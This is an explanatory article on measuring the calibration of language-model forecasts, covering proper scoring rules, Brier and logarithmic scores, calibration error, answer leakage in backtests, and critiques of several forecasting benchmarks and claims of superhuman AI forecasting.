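# Whether language models hold calibrated beliefs about social and economic outcomes, and how their forecasts are measured

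## Forecasting questions, credences and how forecasts are scored

Probability forecasting means assigning an event a number between 0 and 1 before anyone knows the outcome, then checking many such numbers against what happened. Meteorologists developed much of the method to forecast rain, and forecasting tournaments later applied it to wars, elections and economic statistics. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. These models can generate fluent text about next year's inflation, and they will give a percentage if a user asks for one.

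A forecaster's track record can show whether those percentages match events, but even a good record does not establish that they reflect a stable credence, meaning the forecaster's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. This is because a program can produce accurate numbers by copying a betting market.

### A question that someone can settle

The question "Will inflation stay high?" is too vague to score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower question of whether the US Consumer Price Index for urban consumers will show a rise of at least 4.0% over the year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report. The written rules for this question still have to specify which report it means. The bureau normally publishes each month's index in the middle of the following month, so "March 2026 report" could mean the report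 on March prices or the one published in March, which covers February prices. The rules also have to specify whether the published, rounded rate counts, because 3.96% rounds to 4.0%.

A forecasting question is a question about a future event that comes with such rules, and it is resolved when its answer is settled after the outcome is known. A complete example, also from Turtel and colleagues, is whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026, with the forecaster answering as of December 3, 2025. Only a written agreement between the two governments counts, not an informal understanding or a one-sided pause, and official state sources or major international news outlets must confirm it. These conditions change the right answer, because someone who thought a lull in the fighting quite likely could still put the chance of a signed agreement at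 a few percent.

Forecasting questions are sometimes settled wrongly despite having rules for settling them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites mistaken or disputed settlements on Polymarket, a site where people trade on outcomes for real money, and an error rate of 1–5% in a dataset whose builders used automated search to settle the questions.

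A test of a language model also needs a training cutoff, the date after which the model's training data contain nothing, or almost nothing. The outcome has to fall after the cutoff. If the training data run past the publication of the inflation figure, the question tests memory. Paleka and colleagues warn that the cutoff a developer announces is a guide for users, not a guarantee. It is safer to use outcomes that fall after the model's release date.

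### What it could mean for a model to believe 70%

Suppose a model answers the inflation question with "70%". This is its stated probability. The model writes it like any other text, and the number can change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next. For this reason, Turtel and colleagues drew five answers to every test question, with the model's randomness left on.

"The model believes 70%" could instead describe how the model acts. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if inflation reaches 4.0%. An agent that has a credence of 0.7 in that outcome and cares about expected winnings will buy the contract at 60 cents and refuse it at 80. It will also give advice on savings or mortgages that fits a 70% chance. A model might write "70%" and then bet as though the chance were 50%, so experimenters use bets to test credence.

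The phrase could also refer to something inside the network. At each step of writing, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". To produce those probabilities, the network first computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a researcher can try to extract an estimate of the event's likelihood from them. These internal quantities may differ from what the model writes in its answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) cites earlier work by Tian and colleagues, which found that the confidence a model states in words often differs from its next-fragment probabilities.

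Forecasting tests almost always score the stated probability, and the scorer has to know which outcome that probability refers to. Nel put 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for contracts on events, to five models from late 2025. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, gave 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved yes, so if the model had answered "yes" whenever it gave 50 or more, about 40% of its answers would have been right, but 65.3% were. That accuracy and the F1 score Nel reports for the "yes" answers (which combines the share of them that were right with the share of true yeses the model caught) are consistent with roughly 70 answers of "yes" and 230 of "no".

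The most likely explanation is that the model reported its confidence in whichever answer it had just given. Nel scored the numbers as probabilities of "yes", found GPT-5.2-XHigh the worst calibrated of the five models, and concluded that extended reasoning hurts calibration. If a "no" at 95 meant a 5% chance of yes, the data do not support that conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, shows no sign of this problem. Its numbers cover the whole scale, and yes outcomes become more frequent, though unevenly, as the numbers rise.

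### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so if a forecaster gives 70% on a question about inflation and inflation comes in at 3.5%, that result does not by itself show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

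A hypothetical example shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. Forecaster A gives every question a 30% probability, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one question from another. Forecaster B gives 90% to 30 questions, of which 24 resolve yes, and 10% to the other 70, of which 6 resolve yes. B is slightly miscalibrated, since the events in the two groups happen 80% and 8.6% of the time, but B's forecasts are more useful for making decisions.

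A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counted as half. Forecaster A gets 0.5, the value for random guessing, and B gets 0.86. The AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked from low to high, so B would get the same value by saying 51% and 49% instead of 90% and 10%.

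*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the standard score, already draws this distinction. Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, compares 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed and advises the forecaster to adjust his probability scale. He adds that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Judging that also requires knowing how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

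### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let $p$ be the forecast probability of "yes", and let $y$ be 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. The Brier score of the forecast is

$$(p-y)^2$$

and a forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Forecaster B is off by 0.1 on 88 questions and by 0.9 on 12, which gives (88 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.106. Forecaster A gets 0.210.

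Some papers report Brier scores twice as large because they follow Brier's original definition, which sums the squared errors over both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", and so runs from 0 to 2. In his example, which resembles forecaster A on a smaller scale, it rains on 3 of 10 occasions, the forecaster says 0.3 every time, and the score is 0.42. Merkle and Hartman (2018) also use this scale in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. A reader has to halve such scores before comparing them with most results for language models.

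The logarithmic score is

$$y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. A forecast of 90% earns −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it does not. Forecaster A averages −0.611 and B averages −0.369.

B does better than A on both scores, but the logarithmic score penalizes mistaken extreme confidence much more heavily. Suppose B sorts the questions as before but gives 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 90% and 10%. B's Brier score worsens from 0.106 to 0.120, still far better than A's 0.210, but its logarithmic score falls to −0.830, well below A's. A single forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen makes the average logarithmic score minus infinity, but it adds only 1 divided by the number of questions to the average Brier score.

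What the two have in common is properness. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster whose credences follow some distribution gets the best expected score by reporting that distribution, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let the forecaster's true credence be $q$ and the reported number $p$. The expected penalty is

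$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=p^2-2pq+q$$
$$=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so only reporting one's true credence minimizes the expected penalty. Misstating it by 40 points adds 0.16. Someone with a credence of 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper behind the benchmark Prophet Arena, uses these same two scores to distinguish its two example forecasters.

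The expected logarithmic score is $q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $q/p-(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=q$. Reporting any other $p$ lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) notes when using the same score for weather forecasts.

Other scores that look just as natural fail the test. If the penalty is the distance between $p$ and $y$, someone with a credence of 70% expects a penalty of $0.7(1-p)+0.3p=0.7-0.4p$ and minimizes it by forecasting 100%. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is the same whether a forecast is 51% or 99%. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but advise against using it as a main measure.

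A proper score can also easily become improper when it is implemented. Programmers often put a floor under the logarithmic score to avoid infinite penalties. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, shows that a floor of one in a thousand on the probability of the actual outcome makes the score improper. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster with a credence of 99.95% gets the same penalty for reporting 99.95% or 100%, because the floor applies to both. If it does happen, 100% scores slightly better, so the forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate. Errors in settling questions have the opposite effect and reward less extreme forecasts. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, an event with a true chance of 99.9% will be recorded as "yes" only about 98% of the time, so a report of about 98% has the best expected score.

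The theorem concerns a forecaster who wants a good expected score. A language model answering a prompt gains nothing from its score, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model will be candid, but training can supply the missing incentive. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 resolved questions, using a different strictly proper rule as the reward for each of five copies. On 965 further questions, the Brier score fell from 0.186 for the untrained model to between 0.165 and 0.173. In theory, the same report is best under all five rules, but the copies differed. The copy trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, and the one trained on the Brier score discriminated best, with an AUC of 0.751 against 0.741. Differences this small may be due to chance, because the main comparison rests on one training run per rule. Three of the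 paper's authors also work for the company whose software generated the questions. Even a large effect would show only that training improves the stated probabilities, which is compatible with several accounts of what happens inside the model.

The Brier score can also help check what a model's confidence numbers mean. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 22 of 25 geopolitics questions right and had a Brier score of 0.40. If every number was a probability of "yes" and agreed with the model's own answer, a right answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed (22 × 0.25 + 3) / 25 = 0.34. The reported score is higher, so something in the data must break that assumption. Two of the paper's printed examples suggest what it is: a "NO" with confidence 0.34, and a "NO" with confidence 0.85 that the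 paper describes as high confidence. The model seems to have used the number sometimes as the probability of "yes" and sometimes as its confidence in its own answer, as in the Kalshi test. This makes the paper's Brier scores and calibration figures doubtful, but doesn't affect its counts of right answers.

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination into a single figure. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take them apart again. Sort the $N$ forecasts into groups that share the same probability. Let group $k$ hold $n_k$ forecasts of probability $p_k$, let $f_k$ be the share of them that came true, and let $\bar f$ be the share of all questions that resolved yes. Then

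$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so with 30 yeses in 100 it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210 for every forecaster. Forecaster A has a single group, in which the forecast, the frequency and the overall rate are all 0.3, so calibration error and discrimination are both zero. For Forecaster B, who has two groups, the calibration error is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.086)² = 0.003, nearly all of it from the group at 90%. Discrimination is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.3)² = 0.107.

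| | Forecaster A (always 30%) | Forecaster B (90% or 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| + Calibration error | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| − Discrimination | 0.000 | 0.107 |
| = Brier score | 0.210 | 0.106 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the decomposition with little algebra. If each of B's forecasts is replaced by the observed frequency in its group, 90% becomes 80% and 10% becomes 8.6%. The Brier score then drops from 0.106 to 0.103. This drop is the calibration error, and it is also the most that B could gain from recalibration, which adjusts probabilities afterwards using a formula fitted on past outcomes. Discrimination is the difference between the score of a forecaster who knows only the overall rate and the score of the corrected forecasts, 0.210 − 0.103 = 0.107. A model's miscalibration is therefore often easy to repair,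 but no recalibration formula can give forecaster A the knowledge that B has.

As Merkle and Hartman point out, the formula implies that if two forecasters have the same Brier score on the same questions, neither can be better than the other at both calibration and discrimination.

The decomposition suits rain forecasts better than a mixed list of world events. "Yes" always means rain to a meteorologist, but on a list with questions about inflation, coups and film awards, its meaning depends on how each question is worded. Merkle and Hartman warn that the terms of the decomposition change with that wording. Suppose half of the 100 questions are reversed, so that "at least 4.0%" becomes "below 4.0%", and that half contained 15 of the original 30 yeses. Forecaster A now says 30% on fifty questions and 70% on the other fifty, and is still perfectly calibrated with a Brier score of 0.210. But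 half of all questions now resolve yes, so uncertainty is 0.250 and A gets 0.040 for discrimination without knowing anything new. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the terms over the different ways of labelling the answers.

A smaller problem arises when forecasts take many values, such as 62%, 64% and 67%. An analyst then has to merge them into groups and use each group's average, so the terms no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score, as Siegert explains.

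Because the Brier score includes uncertainty, raw scores from different sets of questions can't be compared. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but does no better than the base rate on the others scores about 0.125. One who does no better than the base rate on the rare events but cuts the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and looks better. A partial remedy is the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty term. It is 0 for A and 0.50 for B. ForecastBench, a running benchmark of model forecasts, goes further and adjusts for the difficulty of each question.

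### Expected calibration error

Many papers on language models report calibration by itself, as the expected calibration error or ECE. The usual recipe cuts the scale into ten equal groups, takes the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,|p_k-f_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the average forecast in group $k$. Forecaster B's ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.014 = 0.04. Forecaster A's ECE is zero, the best possible score, even though A's forecasts give no information beyond the overall rate.

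Paleka and colleagues give an example of the same fault. Before a conclave, someone gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% against a forecast of 10%, so the better-informed observer has a worse ECE, despite a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

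The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the lines between groups. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 61% to 100 events, of which 71 happen, and 69% to another 100, of which 59 happen. If the groups are ten points wide, all 200 forecasts fall into one group, whose average forecast and observed frequency are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. Groups five points wide separate the two sets, each of which is off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10.

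Small samples inflate ECE. Chance pushes the observed frequency in each group above or below the forecast, and because ECE uses absolute values, these misses add up instead of cancelling out. Karkar and Chopra compute ECE on 25 questions per category. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's answers were spread evenly across ten groups, with two or three questions in each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.2. GPT-5's values in that study range from 0.09 to 0.26 without news articles, so differences between its categories carry little information, even setting aside the doubt about what the numbers meant.

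With 300 questions the problem is smaller but remains. Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread of forecasts would average about 0.06. The most striking gap in the model's record comes from just 20 questions, where its forecasts averaged 94.6% but only 14 (70%) resolved yes. A result of 14 or fewer would be very unlikely if those forecasts were well calibrated, so the model probably is somewhat overconfident at the top of the scale, but the size of that overconfidence is much less certain than figures given to three decimal places suggest.

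### Why a hundred questions may count as nine

All of these averages become more reliable as the number of questions grows, provided the questions are independent, which they often aren't. For example, whether inflation reaches 4.0%, whether the central bank cuts its rate and whether the ruling party loses seats can all depend on one jump in the oil price. A forecaster who misjudged the oil price will be wrong on all three questions, and one who guessed it correctly will appear highly skilled.

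Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If the scores on $N$ questions all have the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as uncertain as an average over

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1 that comes to about nine. With 1,000 questions of the same kind it is still only ten. Real correlations are uneven, and no single value of $\rho$ describes a benchmark, but the lesson carries over: a thousand questions about one quarter of one year may say less than two hundred that cover several years.

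Nel's test allowed at most two questions from any one recurring series, such as a daily market on the same price. This removes the most obvious duplicates, but questions from different series can still share causes, and all 300 questions resolved within 46 days in October and November 2025. Repeated forecasts of the same question add even less independent evidence. Turtel and colleagues' model answered each of 965 test questions five times, producing 4,825 forecasts, but all five forecasts for a question are scored against the same outcome. The researchers account for this by resampling whole questions to estimate their margins of error, though this method still treats the questions as independent of one another.

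Correlation between questions also makes it possible to win a contest without forecasting well. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that is a coin toss. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers 100% or 0% accordingly. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but half of the time the gambler gets a perfect score of zero and comes first. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it makes honesty the best strategy only for forecasters who want the best expected score, not for those who want the best chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing his answers to maximize his chance of winning. It is unclear whether any language model does something similar, and they doubt it, because current models are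 too inconsistent from question to question. But when dozens of models are compared, the leader may rank first because it was unintentionally overconfident in the same direction on many related questions and happened to be right. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each.

### Human baselines, and what counts as the forecaster

A Brier score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score on the same questions. The least demanding comparison is with the general public, usually volunteers or paid survey respondents not selected for skill. A crowd median, the middle value of many people's forecasts, is harder to beat than most of the people in the crowd, because their individual errors partly cancel. Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The name comes from a four-year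 contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which competitors updated their forecasts daily on hundreds of geopolitical questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus selects its Pro forecasters for their strong records and pays them. Forecasts can also be compared with prediction market prices. If a contract that pays one dollar on "yes" trades at 70 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 70%.

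Published figures for these groups show that Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and leading models of that time 0.122 to 0.136. Nel gives 0.15 to 0.20 as typical of superforecasters. Taken at face value, Nel's range would make superforecasters less accurate than the general public in the benchmark. Both sets of figures are second-hand, and the questions probably differed in difficulty. A fair comparison needs the same questions and the same forecast dates, which Metaculus uses when it scores its bots head-to-head against professionals.

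It matters whether a machine forecast came from a bare model or a forecasting system. A bare model is a language model that gets only a prompt, without search or other tools, so it relies on what it learned in training. A forecasting system, which tournaments call a bot, combines one or more models with search, produces several forecasts and merges them by a rule such as taking the median. Many experiments fall between the two. Turtel and colleagues, for example, gave their model summaries of recent news with each question but did not let it run its own searches.

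Giving a model news improves its forecasts in some categories and worsens them in others. Karkar and Chopra tested the same models without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. GPT-4.1 went from 10 to 17 right answers out of 25 on finance, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 17 to 10 on entertainment. One model correctly predicted without news that the S&P 500 share index would not close above 6,050 on June 13, but switched to the wrong answer after reading headlines about record highs. Some of these changes are noise, since each category had only 25 questions, but the S&P 500 example shows how a forecasting system that adds news can do worse than the model it uses.

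Search also makes it unclear whose judgement a score reflects. Paleka and colleagues point out that many benchmark questions come from prediction platforms where the human forecast is public, so a system that searches can find the market price and repeat it. Its Brier score will then match the market's almost exactly. They propose instead measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, and giving every system tested access to past market prices, so that copying the price doesn't raise the score.

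## Tests on questions whose answers are already known

The most direct way to test a forecaster is to record its forecasts and wait for the outcomes, but a question about inflation a year from now takes a year to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Many studies of language models therefore use a backtest, which tests a model on events that have already happened but that its training data should not cover.

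The researcher collects resolved questions, usually from forecasting platforms or prediction markets, and keeps those that resolved after the model's training cutoff. If the model can search for news, the researcher picks a past date as the forecast date and restricts the search to pages published before it. The model then gives its probabilities, which the researcher can score at once. The researcher can therefore backtest several models on hundreds of questions and repeat the test after every change to the prompt or the search tool.

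The supply of usable questions shrinks as models get newer. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested older models on Metaculus questions from after each model's cutoff. This left 401 yes/no questions for GPT-2, whose training data end in 2017, but only 145 for OLMo-2, whose data end in late 2023.

### A system that came close to the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, backtested a forecasting system on 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions opened on or after June 1, 2023, later than the models' training cutoffs. The researchers used older questions to build and tune the system.

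The researchers simulated up to five forecast dates per question, most of them soon after it opened. For a question that stays open for 70 days, which is about the average, the dates fall roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after opening. They based this spacing on the official closing date, even though many questions resolve sooner. For example, a question about whether SpaceX's Starship will lift off by April 30 can resolve early only if the rocket lifts off, so spacing the dates by the day of resolution would have given the answer away.

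On each date the system wrote search queries and fetched earlier news articles. A smaller model discarded the irrelevant ones and summarized the rest. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 then read the 15 most relevant summaries and gave three probabilities each. The system combined all six in an average that gives less weight to extreme values. One of the two versions had extra training on 6,000 examples of reasoning that had produced more accurate forecasts than the crowd's on older questions.

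| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Best bare model (GPT-4) | 0.208 |
| System without the extra training | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and system combined, with four times the weight on the crowd | 0.146 |

Most of the improvement came from searching the news. Without search or extra training, the system scored 0.206, about the same as the best bare model. Search lowered the score to 0.186, and the extra training lowered it further to 0.179.

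The system did beat the crowd on a selected part of the test, scoring 0.240 against the crowd's 0.247. This part, 22% of all forecasts, contained early forecasts for which the search had found at least five relevant articles and the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%. Halawi and colleagues chose these conditions using a separate set of questions, which guards against choosing conditions that favored the system by chance. But always answering 50% would score 0.25, so both the system and the crowd did only slightly better than that. The researchers also warn that their margins of error are probably too small, because the calculation treats related forecasts as independent.

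The paper's charts show that the full system was well calibrated but slightly underconfident, since events with high forecast probabilities happened even more often than predicted. It rarely gave very low probabilities, and the researchers suspect that safety training made the model hedge. The paper reports a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.42, which is probably a misplaced decimal point. If 0.42 were correct, miscalibration would account for 0.176 (0.42 squared) of the system's Brier score of 0.179, and the system would have had to separate questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no almost perfectly.

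### The claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) described it as better than experienced human forecasters and roughly equal to a crowd of them.

In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot's unadjusted Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.0952. Recalibration lowered the bot's score to 0.0934. The bot was on the right side of 50% for 87.7% of the questions and the crowd for 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

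Critics objected that only the bot's forecasts were recalibrated. Recalibration is a legitimate part of a forecasting system if its formula comes from other questions, but the same formula or another might have improved the crowd's score too, and the bot came second without recalibration. The sample is also too small to support a ranking. If the gap between the two scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 across questions, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.004, twice the bot's lead of 0.0018.

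The most damaging objection came from Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier study, who tried to repeat the result by running the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his Brier scores of 0.195 for the bot and 0.141 for the crowd. The new questions were probably harder, since the crowd also scored worse on them than on the original 177, but that does not explain why the bot fell 0.054 behind a crowd it had previously matched. The replication was informal, and Halawi had built a competing system.

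Halawi attributed the result to leakage. The bot's developers had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, but he found that it could identify Mike Johnson as Kevin McCarthy's replacement as speaker of the US House of Representatives. The change happened at the end of October, and the Metaculus dataset included a question about it. Critics also suspected that the bot's news search had returned articles with wrong dates. It is unclear how much either problem contributed to the original score.

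FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* called the public claims of four papers from 2024 misleading, including this one and Halawi's. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges that this gives it a conflict of interest, since its work would lose much of its value if a simple program built around a language model could forecast better than people.

### How the answers leak

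Search is a likely source of leakage because a web page can change while its publication date stays the same. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated January 14, 2024, but mentioned that the organization had won the Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

A search engine can leak information about later events even if every page it returns is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, articles about US politics ranked high, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A forecaster in 2019 would not have had that hint about which articles would matter later.

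Filters only partly solve this. Phan and colleagues' bot discarded articles that obviously contained later information, but such a filter can miss some. Discarding articles can also make the system look more accurate than it is, as Paleka and colleagues point out, because an article that was later updated may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome and misled anyone who read it at the time. Searching a stored archive with reliable dates and ranking the pages by simple word matching is safer, but is likely to find worse material.

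Inexact training cutoffs are another source of leakage. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it that its cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date, November 15. They add that this may not be leakage, because October newspapers had discussed a November visit and the model could have guessed the day. Leaving a buffer of a few months after the announced cutoff reduces the risk. With economic statistics, a model may have memorized the published figures.

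The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers, even to a model without search or training data from after the questions were asked. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died. A model that can identify the test as a 2025 backtest can answer "no" without any information about her health.

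Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset were of this kind. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have been resolved by early 2024 only if the answer was "yes". The effect on the result was probably small. If the system had scored zero on all of these questions and would otherwise have scored 0.25, its average would have improved by about 0.01, a third of its gap with the crowd. Any effect would also have favoured the system, which still scored worse than the crowd.

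Questions that a program writes from old news articles can be worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a dataset by Dai and colleagues, which includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that before the event. The dataset also includes altered versions of its questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes/no questions right.

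### KalshiBench

Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, tested five models from late 2025. The models ran without search, so they could not look up the answers. Nel started with 1,531 questions from the Kalshi exchange, kept those that closed after October 1, 2025, and drew 300 of these at random. October 1 was the latest announced training cutoff among the five models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had an October 2025 cutoff, so for them there was no gap between the cutoff and the earliest allowed closing date.

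The table shows Nel's scores and two counts that help interpret them. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 are models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Answers of "no" | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
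| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.433 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

Since 40% of the questions resolved yes, a forecaster who always said 40% would have scored 0.240. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident.

GPT-5.2 seems to have reported confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes", and three other models seem to have often done the same. At least 162 of DeepSeek's "no" answers, 141 of Kimi's and 111 of Qwen's came with a number of 50 or more. If so, the four models' Brier scores and ECEs largely measure how they misread the scale. Claude may have as few as 14 mismatched answers, and those might just be close calls.

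The last two columns are more reliable. Average confidence counts both 95 and 5 as 95% confidence, so it hardly matters which scale the model used. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. The gap is 16 points for Qwen, 12 for Kimi and 9 for DeepSeek. All four are probably overconfident, although GPT-5.2 is less so than its ECE of 0.395 suggests. Claude's gap of 4.5 points could be due to chance.

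The three models that Nel labels as using extended or enhanced reasoning have the widest gaps. This is weak evidence that reasoning causes overconfidence, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. The prompt also told every model to reason before answering. A better test would run one model at several reasoning settings on the same questions.

Nel's superforecaster figures, which include an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05, come from questions outside the Kalshi set. In the Kalshi set, 28% of the questions are about sport and 16% about entertainment, so the difference between Claude's Brier score of 0.227 and the superforecasters' 0.15 to 0.20 could reflect the questions as much as the forecasters. Kalshi's own prices would have allowed a comparison on the same questions. The set also covers very little of the economy, with only four questions about economics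 and eight about finance.

### Subjects and news

Karkar and Chopra designed their test to compare performance across subjects. They gathered about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, covering January to July 2025. They removed markets with little trading and used a language model to filter out personal or trivial questions, such as a daily coin flip. That left 392 questions, from which they drew 25 in each of six subjects. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these questions.

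The table averages the four models' accuracy and adds GPT-5's ECE as an example.

| Subject | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news | GPT-5's ECE without news | GPT-5's ECE with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
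| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The difference between geopolitics and finance is probably not due to chance, even with only 25 questions each, but it may not reflect greater skill. If most of the geopolitics questions asked whether something dramatic would happen soon, a forecaster who always said "no" would also do well. The ECE values are much less informative because the samples are small and it is unclear which scale the models used.

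Comparing a model with a crowd on the same questions partly controls for difficulty. Halawi and colleagues' system was behind the crowd by 0.075 on arts and recreation, 0.051 on economics and business, 0.027 on politics, and 0.004 on sports. They caution that some of this variation may be noise.

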